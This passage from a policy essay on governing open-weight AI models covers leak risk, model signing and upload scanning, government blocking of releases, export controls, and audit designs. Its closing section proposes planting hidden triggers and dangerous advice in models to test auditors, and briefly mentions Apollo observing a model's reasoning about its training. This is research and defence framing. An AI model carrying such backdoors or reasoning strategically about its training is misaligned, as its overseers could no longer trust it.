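A leaked model would be as hard to recall as a published one. If each of 1,000 approved researchers had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 50 researchers it would be about 5%. A safe programme would therefore have to be small, which would exclude most of the outsiders whose scrutiny makes open models valuable. Researchers without a university or a well-known employer would probably find it hardest to be admitted. Özcan and colleagues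 accept that verified access and sandboxes need continuing money and staff, which a small developer may not have.

Restricted downloads help with tracing, because the developer knows who has a copy. The developer could also hide a different mark in each copy to identify the source of a leak, although Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat such marks with some effort.

### What repositories can check

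*Responsibility follows control* would make distributors responsible for a model's provenance (the record of where it came from) and the integrity of its files. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, proposes digital signatures, among other measures. Even a small developer can sign a file with a secret key at almost no cost, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the pharmacy's supplier had altered a signed model, the original signature would no longer match. Unlike a hash, a signature also shows whose key approved the file.

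Repositories can also scan uploads for malicious code. Özcan and colleagues report that Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models on Hugging Face. Such scanners protect the downloader's computer but aren't designed to detect whether a model gives bad advice about medicines.

Identity checks on uploaders would help the injured patient more, because the patient might then be able to find and sue the person who fine-tuned the chatbot's model. The checks would also expose researchers who publish anonymously because they fear an employer or a government. A repository could limit the checks to modified versions of the most capable models. People could still share files privately, and some would move to a site with looser rules, as Civitai users did when it banned models of real people.

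Tse and colleagues note that a model's restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. A repository could copy the restrictions automatically whenever an uploader names the parent model. A business such as the triage firm would then find it harder to say that it had never seen the warning, though this would not stop a criminal.

### When a government should block a release

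Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the answer to two questions was yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people already have?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, or would people simply get the model from another country or website?

Buytaert uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and fake nude images however common they become. The test also covers closed models. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed this line, but he thought one eventually would.

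Blocking one model may only delay the danger. If another developer publishes an equally capable model four months later, the government has gained four months. That delay could help a lot if software makers use it to fix the flaws the model can find, but very little if the danger is a biological virus that takes years to defend against.

Requiring clear evidence could also prevent a government from blocking a dangerous release. If it saw a 20% chance that a model would help someone start a pandemic, it would not have clear evidence, yet few people would want it to allow the release. But a much lower standard would let officials block almost anything they disliked. A short compulsory delay for testing would partly solve this problem, since the government would need less evidence to postpone a release than to forbid it. The government would also need the right to examine the model before release,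 or it might get the evidence only after publication.

In the United States, constitutional law may limit both powers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that even so, any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

### Chinese models and export controls

By mid-October 2026, the US government had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The list restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. Zhou describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical measures by companies such as Anthropic to stop competitors from copying their models' abilities. Listing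 a developer would make it harder for Americans to sell it chips, but would not in itself stop an American hospital from downloading its model.

Export controls take effect quickly on a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Independent researchers who were testing the models also lost access, which would not have happened if they had downloaded copies. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

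Chips are one such chokepoint. Since 19 November, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule could slow the training of the next Chinese models and make it harder for their developers to run paid services, but it does not restrict GLM-5.3, which people can already run on their own machines.

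Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do badly on Buytaert's second question because, as Amodei pointed out, the ban would not bind criminals. It would mainly restrict start-ups and researchers who cannot afford to train their own model. Neither the ban nor the chip rule would help anyone verify a claim, trace an attack or recover damages.

China's government might restrict open release. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both more openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

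### How to compare controlled access with open weights

Researchers could compare controlled access with open access by testing models whose weights are already public. The organisers would first plant flaws in the models, such as hidden triggers and rare pieces of dangerous advice, and put some false statements in the documentation. One team would get the access a closed developer typically offers, perhaps 20 business days and a limited view of the model's internals. The other would have the weights and no deadline. If the team with the weights found 60 of the planted flaws and the team with controlled access found the same 60, the organisers could be about 95% confident that controlled access misses fewer than one in 20 of the similar flaws that open access would catch.

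Planted flaws may not resemble real ones, so staged releases would be a useful second source of evidence. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could give an independent body a sealed file of its vetted testers' findings. A year later, researchers could open the file and count the serious problems that only the public had found. Problems that nobody was looking for, such as the reasoning about training that Apollo noticed in GLM-5.3, would be the most informative, because a contract that lists the permitted tests in advance may not allow the work that would uncover them.

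Good results would mean little if only a few favoured organisations had access, so closed developers would also have to report how many qualified researchers asked for access, how many received it, and how many could publish without the company's approval. If a developer could reject its harshest critics without giving a reason, its controlled access would not be an adequate substitute for published weights, however many flaws the admitted testers found.

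An injured person needs access to the model too, often years after the developer has retired it. A closed developer could deposit an exact copy of every version it sells with an independent custodian, who would let court-appointed experts test it. Mock trials would show whether this works. One group of experts would use the deposited copy and another downloaded weights, and the organisers would compare the groups' costs and their conclusions about what caused the harm.
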